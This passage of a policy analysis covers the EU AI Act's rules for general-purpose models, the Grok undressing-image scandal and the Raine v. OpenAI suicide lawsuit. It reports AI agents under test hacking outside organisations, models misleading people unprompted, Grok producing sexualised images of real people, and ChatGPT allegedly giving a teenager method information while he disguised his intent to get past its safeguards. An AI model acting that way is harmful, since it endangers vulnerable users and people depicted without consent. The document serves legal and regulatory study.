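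The Act's rules on misuse are weaker than they look. In Recital 65, part of the explanatory preamble, legislators wrote that foreseeable misuse covers "readily predictable human behaviour". They added that providers should not have to give a system extra training to address such misuse, but encouraged them to consider it. Article 9 is also awkwardly drafted, because the step that requires protective measures refers only to risks from intended use, while a later paragraph requires providers to reduce the risks they find at any step. A provider might argue that it must evaluate misuse but need not prevent it. That argument would probably fail, because the recital calls for measures against risks from both intended use and misuse.

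Providers also have some control over whether their product is high-risk. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and, among other changes, narrowed the definition of a "safety component", one of the features that can make a system high-risk. AI now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A feature intended only for convenience or efficiency does not qualify.

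### Why general-purpose models did not fit

A language model has no single intended purpose. Article 3 defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Under the 2021 scheme, the developer of such a model could have named a few harmless purposes, forbidden high-risk ones in its terms of use, and left the duties to any customer who ignored them.

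This can still happen with products built on these models. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, its AI assistant, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The company may then become the legal provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed Copilot's purpose to a high-risk one. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers without realising it.

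The company can fairly be held responsible for breaking Microsoft's policy. But it did not train the model and can't inspect the training data, so it may be unable to find out why Copilot's output favors some applicants. A rule that depends on purpose can put the duty on whoever chose the use, even when another party is better able to correct the fault.

The EU began moving towards regulating models themselves before ChatGPT made the issue much more prominent. In May 2022, France proposed rules for "foundation models", meaning general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The rules would apply regardless of how people used the models. France then held the presidency of the Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate EU laws. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later.

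In 2023 the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, published a report signed by more than 50 experts and institutions, arguing that some harm occurs before any application exists. For example, a developer may violate people's privacy when collecting training data, and no rule for hiring software can prevent that. In June 2023 the European Parliament approved a version of the Act that covered all foundation models. Some governments thought this too broad, so the Commission suggested two tiers, with light duties for most models and stricter ones for the most capable.

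### The French, German and Italian paper

France, Germany and Italy circulated their reply on 18 November 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), an informal negotiating paper, the three governments wrote that the inherent risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and the division into two tiers.

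They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing the model's abilities, limits, intended use and test results. A public body could check the cards, but there would be no penalties at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and didn't correct the violations, governments could consider sanctions after an observation period and a study of what had gone wrong.

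The paper closely matched what two European AI companies were asking for. Jonas Andrulis, the head of Germany's Aleph Alpha, had said in October that he would regulate "use cases" but "foundational technology not at all". Arthur Mensch, the head of France's Mistral AI, told TIME that rules should "target applications, not infrastructure", and that only such rules could be enforced. In practice, this would have put duties on deployers, though neither man explicitly asked for that. If the law covers only applications, the companies that build and use them have to comply, even when the fault lies in a model they bought.

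Mistral also had political connections through Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who was one of its owners and advisers. In June 2023 he helped organise a letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the Parliament's text would leave Europe behind the United States, and in October he said that the Act could "kill" Mistral. Large American technology companies had lobbied to weaken the Act throughout its development.

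Members of the European Parliament rejected the idea. Axel Voss, a German member, wrote that the Parliament could not accept the three governments' proposal. A few days before the paper circulated, the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak had called the governments' preference for little more than transparency "an absolute no go". The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus also worried about weaker rules for foundation models.

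France's change of position is good evidence that commercial interests can influence what a law regulates. Its government proposed rules for models in 2022, before it had Mistral to protect, and opposed them in 2023. Nothing in the paper suggests that models had become safer in the meantime. Still, the argument about small companies deserved an answer, regardless of who made it. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, feared that very large firms could manage the paperwork while companies like Aleph Alpha struggled. The two-tier plan would have addressed much of this concern by exempting most models from the strict duties, though not for companies that hoped to build models as advanced as the leading ones.

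The Commission nearly gave in to the three governments. On 19 November it presented a version in which the most powerful models would have faced only an additional, non-binding code. But the final Act imposes binding duties on both tiers of models, backed by fines. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, which is all that remains of the three governments' approach.

### Duties for models with systemic risk

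Under European Commission guidelines, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10²³ computing operations. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the provider of such a model must document technical information about it. Heavier duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk of significant effects on the EU that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through products built on a model.

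Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It must update the threshold as technology changes, and its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* lists the figure as "currently under review".

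Providers of these models have four further duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyberattacks

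The duty to mitigate covers risks from a model's development, release and use, so a developer cannot refuse to plan for a danger just because a criminal would be to blame for it. The Act's definition of a serious incident also does not depend on who is to blame. It includes an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads, even indirectly, to a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights rules, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

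### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. A developer that doesn't sign it has to show the Commission that it complies by other means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must always assess four risks:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.* The main fear is that a model could help someone build or use a weapon, so this category usually assumes a human wrongdoer.
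- *Cyber offence.* The typical attacker is a criminal or a state using a model to break into computers. But in 2026 AI agents under test hacked outside organisations, so an attack does not always need a person who intended it.
- *Loss of control.* The danger is that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down, and nobody has to want this to happen.
- *Harmful manipulation.* A propagandist could use a model to mislead voters, or a model could mislead people unprompted because its training had rewarded this.

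The developer has to analyse how likely and severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and add safeguards until it is. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that this process should come before major decisions, such as a release or a large training run. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents or damage to democratic processes.

Because the Texas law focuses on intent, it probably would not cover a model that escapes its developer's control. The Code, like California's SB 53, covers both misuse and malfunction. The Code's weakness is that the developer also judges what level of risk is acceptable.

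### What rules for models miss

Newsom's objection that smaller models can also be dangerous applies to the AI Act too. A developer that trains a model with slightly fewer than 10²⁵ operations avoids the presumption of systemic risk, though the model may still qualify on its capabilities if someone identifies them. The Act compares those capabilities with those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A cheap model that equals the best model of two years ago could be just as useful to a terrorist as the older one was, yet no longer count as advanced.

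The Act also leaves a gap for modified models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that people who fine-tune a general-purpose model do not automatically take on a provider's duties. This spares thousands of small firms that adapt a model to their own documents, but it may also spare someone who downloads an open-weight model and cheaply trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

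Ordinary fraud mostly falls outside the systemic-risk duties, even when a very large model helps to commit it. The loan applicant who asked a budgeting chatbot for false payslips didn't need one of the most advanced models, so the risk was not specific to them. The high-risk rules would not help much either, because they could cover the bank's scoring software, which assesses people's credit, but not the chatbot that forged the payslips. Since August 2026, providers have had to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. These might warn a bank, but a fraudster can avoid them by retyping the payslip.

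Rules for models also do little about careless deployment. If the budgeting company switches off its filter for forged documents, the model's developer may still have done everything the Code requires. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety depends on context is strongest in such cases.

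Legislators have also softened a duty that might have made deployers more careful. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since the July 2026 amendments, these companies only have to take measures to support that understanding. Lawmakers said that strict duties did not suit every company and especially burdened small ones.

### Enforcement and delays

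The rules on high-risk uses, the core of the 2021 proposal, are still not in force. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and National Law Review confirms that the duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. As of early December 2026, the main dates are:

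| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of adults without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

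In the Omnibus, legislators blamed the postponement on late technical standards and on member states that had not yet set up the authorities and procedures for checking products. Because of the postponement, the rules for models, which negotiators added last, are in force before most of the rules for uses. A developer of an advanced model already has to test it for loss of control, while an employer's duties under the high-risk rules for hiring software do not begin for another year.

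The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). However, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mätzler found the requests more complex than their official title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their Article 55 duties. In September, a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the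 EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The EU's AI Office has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that hacked outside organisations, after finding the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer could argue that a model still in testing is exempt. The Commission could answer that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.

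*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was still gathering information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

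Enforcement for high-risk uses will depend largely on national authorities. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would act as their single point of contact. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had done so, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

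## Grok's sexualised images: offences for users and duties for the tool's maker

The EU's new ban on AI systems that make sexual images followed a scandal over Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok is built into X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which belongs to the same group. In the winter of 2025–26, people used Grok to alter photographs of women and children so that they appeared undressed. X blamed the people who typed the requests, but regulators and many legislators came to blame the companies as well.

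### The images and their number

In late December 2025, anyone on X could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to put the woman in it in a bikini. Grok's account then posted the result publicly under the original. Ordinary photos were enough, as Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes, and the victims included celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors. Users also had Grok show children in sexual positions and sometimes being physically hurt, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

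The independent researcher Genevieve Oh, The New York Times, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, each estimated the scale from what Grok posted on X.

| Estimate by | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours, 5–6 January | Reviewed the images that Grok's account posted | About 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour |
| The New York Times | Nine days around New Year | Classified a sample with AI models | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, out of 4.4 million images |
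| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Examined a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million | About 3 million sexualised images, some 23,000 of them appearing to show children |

CCDH's total is the highest partly because it includes pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. CCDH did not look at the users' requests, so it could not tell which of the people shown had agreed. Its figure for children is extrapolated from only about a hundred images in the sample, and some sexualised pictures of children fall outside the legal definition of abuse material. The method therefore does not support Vergnolle's statement that Grok's users made "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But even Oh's rate comes to about 160,000 images a day. She found that the five leading websites for such pictures averaged 79 an hour, or about 1,900 a day.

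### X's answer

On 4 January 2026, X's safety account wrote that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would suffer "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Musk had posted much the same the day before. This treats Grok as a tool, like a camera, and its user as the only wrongdoer. The comparison with uploading is inexact, because an uploader brings an existing picture to X, whereas here xAI's software made the picture and xAI's account published it.

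Three days later, Grok was still producing sexualised images of well-known women and of minors, Jaruszewski (2026), in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, reported. X then made these changes:

- On 9 January it let only paying subscribers make and edit images through Grok's public account. Grok's separate app and website stayed open to everyone else. The British prime minister's office complained that X had turned the making of unlawful images into a "premium service".
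- On 14 January it said that it had stopped the account from editing photos of real people into revealing clothes such as bikinis, for paying users too.
- In the same announcement it promised to block the generation of such images of real people in countries where they are illegal.

X defended the limit to paying users partly by saying it would help hold abusers accountable, presumably because a payment card identifies its owner. The limit therefore fits X's view that the users were to blame. The block of 14 January applies to all users. It came ten days after X's warning to users, so the company could probably have imposed it much sooner. The block was incomplete, since Reuters reporters still obtained sexualised images from Grok in February.

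### Offences for users

The British Parliament had already passed a law covering the users X blamed. *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 138* (2025) is headed "Creating, or requesting the creation of, purported intimate image of adult". It applies even if nobody shares the image. Because it covers requests, a defendant would gain little by arguing that Grok "created" the picture. *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, the part of the Act that contains the offence, allows consent to be "general consent covering the particular act", as when a model agrees in advance to any edits a studio makes.

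Charlotte Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, had campaigned for such an offence, as had several women's groups. The Act became law in the summer of 2025, but ministers did not bring this section into force, and critics accused them of delaying, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*. A minister signed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* on 15 January, and the offence took effect on 6 February. Public anger over Grok thus changed the law's start date without changing its wording. Because criminal offences do not apply retroactively, the delay means prosecutors can't use this one against the many people who asked Grok for such images in the worst weeks, although sharing intimate images without consent was already a crime.

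The main American law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a federal crime to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. That includes a "digital forgery", meaning a realistic fake made with AI or other software. If the forgery shows an adult, the prosecutor must also prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

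Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager, was one of the Act's best-known advocates. A classmate had used an AI app to turn her photos into fake nudes, and Snapchat took most of a year to remove them. The classmate and the slow platform were the obvious culprits, and Congress wrote a rule for each but none for the app's makers. Meta was among the technology companies that supported the bill.

The Act is poorly suited to images made with Grok. Someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it has not published it, as the offence requires. Someone who asked for one in a public reply on X wanted it published, but Grok's account posted it, so a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the request was enough to convict the user. Most of the bikini pictures would fall outside the Act anyway, because an intimate image must show uncovered private parts or sexual conduct.

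### Removing the images

The other half of the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements. Platforms had until May 2026 to prepare, so X did not yet have this duty in January. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that British rules now set the same deadline, while EU law sets none. In September, Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications and online safety regulator, warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes.

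A removal duty helps the victim even if nobody learns who made the picture. But someone has to find the picture first, and by then others may have copied it. At the rate Oh measured, Grok would have posted over 300,000 more images before the 48-hour deadline for removing the first one.

The strictest EU duties apply only to the largest platforms, but much sexual deepfake material is on small sites, often abroad. Shultz and colleagues searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and connected 50 of them with sexual deepfakes. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members. The count of 50 includes weak connections, such as search results that may only have used a politician's name to attract visitors. The researchers found manipulated images online for eight members, all women. Another 22 members had pages that paired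 their biography or portrait with a link to an undressing app.

### Whether a ban on nudification tools covers Grok

A "nudification" app is software that digitally undresses people in photos. In December 2025, before most of the Grok images existed, the British government announced a plan to ban such tools. England's children's commissioner had called for a ban months earlier. Parliament has since added a section to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, *Purported intimate image generators*, under which it is a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator" of purported intimate images.

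Those words suit an app with no other purpose better than they suit Grok, which people also use to write emails and draw cartoons. A prosecutor could argue that xAI supplied the editing feature for whatever its users wanted, including undressing people, but xAI would reply that its own rules forbade that use. The "sole intent" test in Texas fits Grok even less well.

The EU wrote a broader rule. Euronews (2026) explains that before 2026 the EU had dealt with nudification through laws on content, privacy and transparency. The Commission's original Omnibus proposal of November 2025 did not include a ban, but members of the European Parliament asked for one in March, after the scandal. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, they wanted to exempt systems with effective safety measures.

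The amendment that the European Union adopted in July forbids companies to sell or supply an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. It applies in two situations. Either making such images is the system's intended purpose, or it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The second situation covers general-purpose systems. It would lead to roughly these results:

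| System | Position under the EU ban |
|---|---|
| An app advertised for undressing people | Banned, because this is its intended purpose |
| A general chatbot that undresses people on a plain request, with no working filter | Banned, because the result is foreseeable and easy to repeat |
| The same chatbot with up-to-date filters, which one user defeats with an elaborate trick | Probably allowed, if the provider corrects the weakness once it knows of it |
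| An open-weight model that a user has to retrain before it will make such images | Probably allowed, if the retraining counts as a "significant technical modification" |
| A chatbot that puts a clothed woman in a bikini | Allowed, because the picture reveals no intimate parts |

A system that behaved as Grok did in early January would therefore be illegal today if it produced nudes. But the preamble excludes "realistic partially nude depictions where intimate parts are not revealed", such as the many bikini pictures, so a large share of CCDH's three million images would probably fall outside the ban. The block that X announced on 14 January was stricter than the later law on this point.

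Part of the wording resembles a paper that AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies automated systems, published while legislators were negotiating. The group argued that providers and deployers with proper safeguards should not be liable for misuse by third parties or for "jailbreaks", tricks that defeat the safeguards. It was especially concerned about open-source developers. The final text gives providers much of this protection, but only while their safeguards are good enough. The White House's proposed protection for developers has no such condition.

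The ban does little about individual users. It forbids deployers from using a system "for the purpose of" making these images, but private users of a chatbot are not deployers, so national criminal law has to deal with them. A separate EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to produce and publicly share sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm, but they have until June 2027 to comply.

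*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) quotes Michael McNamara, who helped lead the Parliament's negotiations, as saying that victims had been left to seek a remedy after discovering an image, and that the EU was now "stopping it at source". Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On 2 December, the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so providers do not yet know exactly which safeguards will count as adequate.

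### The investigations of X

Ofcom contacted X in early January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a social network must assess the risk of illegal content, remove such content swiftly once aware of it, and "take or use proportionate measures to prevent individuals from encountering" the worst kinds, which include intimate image abuse. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom can also ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw from a site, or to have it blocked in the UK.

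These duties apply to X as the place where people saw the images. Ofcom also examined xAI, the company that made Grok, but decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the internet or produces pornography, so many chatbots are partly or wholly exempt (Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). Two weeks after Ofcom's decision, Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to close this gap by extending the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers.

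CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* recounts that Ofcom called X's new restrictions in January a "welcome development" but continued its investigation. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok using their own accounts and devices. They found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes see pornography on X. This fault had little to do with Grok, and X corrected it. On 14 October Ofcom dropped the child-protection part of the case for the time being to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open in early December, with no finding against X.

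Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X* reported that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in January that the public and the victims would "not accept any delay". Part of the problem is procedural. In *Online Safety Act*, an October letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) explained that only a court can order emergency restrictions, and that an interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a final one. Griffiths suggested that Parliament might let Ofcom itself order a company to act in urgent cases. With that power, Ofcom could have ordered X in the first week of January to switch off the editing feature.

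In late January the European Commission opened its own investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. Otherwise, any platform could avoid scrutiny of a risky feature by assigning it to a sister company. The British inquiry met a similar problem because Ofcom's powers did not extend to xAI.

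Vergnolle blames the companies, writing that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built, in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". The evidence includes internal documents, reported by The Washington Post, which suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Plaintiffs have also accused xAI of leaving out standard safeguards and of training Grok on abuse material, but they have not proved these claims in court. By March, French prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to raise X's value. If they are right, the cause of the harm was, in Deborah Stone's terms, intentional rather than inadvertent.

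The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December. It has fined X €120 million under the same law, but for breaking transparency rules. The US government is supporting Musk's challenge to that fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Vergnolle reports intense American pressure on the EU to enforce the law less strictly.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it had not enforced its existing rules, which is a fair criticism in X's case. But the Digital Services Act's risk-assessment duties apply only to very large services, so they would not cover the maker of a small undressing app. The amended AI Act does cover such a maker, though national authorities can enforce it only if they can find the company.

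### What punishing users can and cannot do

X was right that its users had done wrong. A person who asks a chatbot to undress a classmate has chosen the victim and knows she hasn't agreed. If the law treated the picture only as a product defect, it would ignore what the user did to the victim. The victim often knows the culprit, as Elliston Berry did, so the police have someone to question. A criminal offence also covers people who make such images on their own computers with an open-weight model.

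Prosecuting individual users is a weak defence against what happened on X. If prosecutors had charged users over only one in every thousand of CCDH's three million images, they would have had about 3,000 cases from eleven days. Many of the accounts were anonymous, so the police would first have had to get the owners' details from X. Some owners lived in countries where the victim's police have no authority and where the request may not have been a crime. Making users pay for the feature makes them easier to identify, but it doesn't solve the problems of caseload or jurisdiction, and it gives the company income from the people it says it wants to punish.

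Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask what would have changed if one party had acted differently. Any single user holding back would have changed almost nothing, but xAI could have prevented most of the images by blocking these edits before it released the feature. That makes xAI the least-cost avoider for most of this harm.

Nudification websites were already available in December, but Oh's figures suggest that they produced only a small fraction of the images Grok did once making one took a single short reply on X. Most of the people who used Grok this way were probably taking advantage of how easy it was, and a working filter would have stopped many of them. Some determined users would have gone to a nudification website or another tool instead, but the police would have had far fewer offenders to find.

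## Raine v. OpenAI: misuse as a defence in court

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company accuses the victim himself of misuse, whereas the people who used Grok to digitally undress classmates and strangers harmed someone else. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability.

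### The family's claims

Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began telling it about suicidal thoughts, TechSpot reported. His parents say the chatbot later gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to write a suicide note.

The family's *First Amended Complaint* traces this to the design of GPT-4o, the model Raine was using. It remembered personal details between conversations, wrote as though it felt empathy, and flattered its users. The family argues that OpenAI chose these features to keep people talking. By March 2025, Raine was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day with ChatGPT. OpenAI's moderation software, which scans messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. According to the family, OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation,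 although they cut off users who asked for copyrighted song lyrics.

The family also blames OpenAI for rushing the launch of GPT-4o. They say Altman moved it to the day before a Google event in May 2024, which cut months of planned safety testing to a week. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would call this kind of competition a structural cause, but the family uses it as evidence against one company.

In October 2025 the parents added a more serious accusation. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint, gives their account of how OpenAI changed its instructions to the model:

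- From 2022 to May 2024, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse conversations about self-harm.
- Days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI told it to stay in such conversations, without encouraging or enabling self-harm.
- In February 2025, two months before Raine died, OpenAI took suicide off its list of fully disallowed content and told the model to take care in risky situations.

The family's lawyers say these changes turn the case from one of reckless indifference into one of intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages (Ostrovsky, 2025). In Stone's terms, the lawyers replaced an inadvertent cause with an intentional one.

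The evidence for intent looks weaker than the evidence for carelessness. A company might keep a suicidal person talking because a flat refusal could leave that person alone. The clinicians whose open letter the family cites wanted ChatGPT to say that it is not human and direct the user to a crisis line or a trusted person, rather than just refuse. But a decent motive would not make the product safe, and most of the family's claims do not depend on intent.

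### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death and attributed the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Tangermann, in *OpenAI Says Boy’s Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*, quotes this passage and reports that OpenAI accused Raine of breaking its terms of use by using ChatGPT while underage and for a forbidden purpose. The terms also include an instruction not to treat the chatbot's output as the only source of truth.

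OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). It says he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past these warnings (The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). It also says he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and told the chatbot that people he trusted had ignored his appeals for help.

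OpenAI also listed Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms, among its defences. Defendants usually list every defence they might want later, so this does not yet amount to the serious reliance on Section 230 that Tran had looked for but not found.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Outsiders can't yet check either account properly. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the family had quoted the chats selectively, but it filed the transcripts under seal. The timing of the hundred referrals matters a good deal, and the total doesn't show whether they came at the most dangerous moments or mostly at others.

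The case has not reached a jury. According to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), a judge joined it to eleven other suits against OpenAI in February 2026 and paused them all until they were assigned their own judge. OpenAI supported this, but Raine's father opposed it. In July, Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there could soon be 50 suits and that the litigation could take years. By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

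### The product-liability tests

In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to prove that the company was careless. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff only has to prove that a defect in the product caused the injury. California recognises two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. It fails the second if the risks of the design outweigh the benefits, and under this test, once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that they don't. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger that it knew or could have known about at the time.

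Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse completely defeats a claim against a product's maker only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably foresee it, and it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Less extraordinary misuse may only reduce the damages. For example, everyone knows that people stand on kitchen chairs to change light bulbs, so if a seat breaks under someone standing on it, the maker can't defend itself by saying that chairs are for sitting. The maker does have a good defence if someone props up a car with the chair and crawls underneath.

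Applied to *Raine*, the tests produce these disagreements:

| Question | The family's version | OpenAI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Is ChatGPT a product? | Yes, OpenAI designed it for a mass market | No, it is a service |
| Was the design defective? | It encouraged dependence and never ended dangerous conversations | It directed Raine to help more than 100 times |
| Did users have a proper warning? | No one warned families about dependence or failing safeguards | The terms forbade this use and told users not to rely on the output alone |
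| Was the use foreseeable? | Yes, a distressed teenager confided in a chatbot built to invite it | No, he broke the terms and got around the safeguards |
| What caused the death? | ChatGPT was a substantial factor | Raine was at serious risk long before he used it |

If OpenAI wins on the first question, the family loses its strict-liability claims but can still argue negligence.

Some of the family's best evidence about ChatGPT's design comes from OpenAI. On the day the parents sued, the company wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on a test of refusing requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but only 73.5% in longer conversations. An ordinary consumer would hardly expect a safety feature to weaken as a conversation grew longer and the user more distressed. The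 complaint is a little inconsistent, since the family relies on this weakness here but elsewhere calls it a distraction from OpenAI's decision to drop the refusal rule.

It is less clear how a court would weigh ChatGPT's risks against its benefits. OpenAI could point to lonely or suicidal people whom ChatGPT has comforted or sent to a helpline. The family has to show, in practice, that a safer design was possible. In October 2025 OpenAI announced an update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that cut the responses falling short of its standards by 65–80%. OpenAI compared the update with an earlier version of GPT-5, so the result suggests that large improvements were possible but doesn't prove that OpenAI could have fixed GPT-4o before Raine died. California courts don't let plaintiffs use later improvements to prove negligence but do allow them as evidence in strict-liability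 cases, which is another reason the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service matters.

### Whether OpenAI could foresee the use

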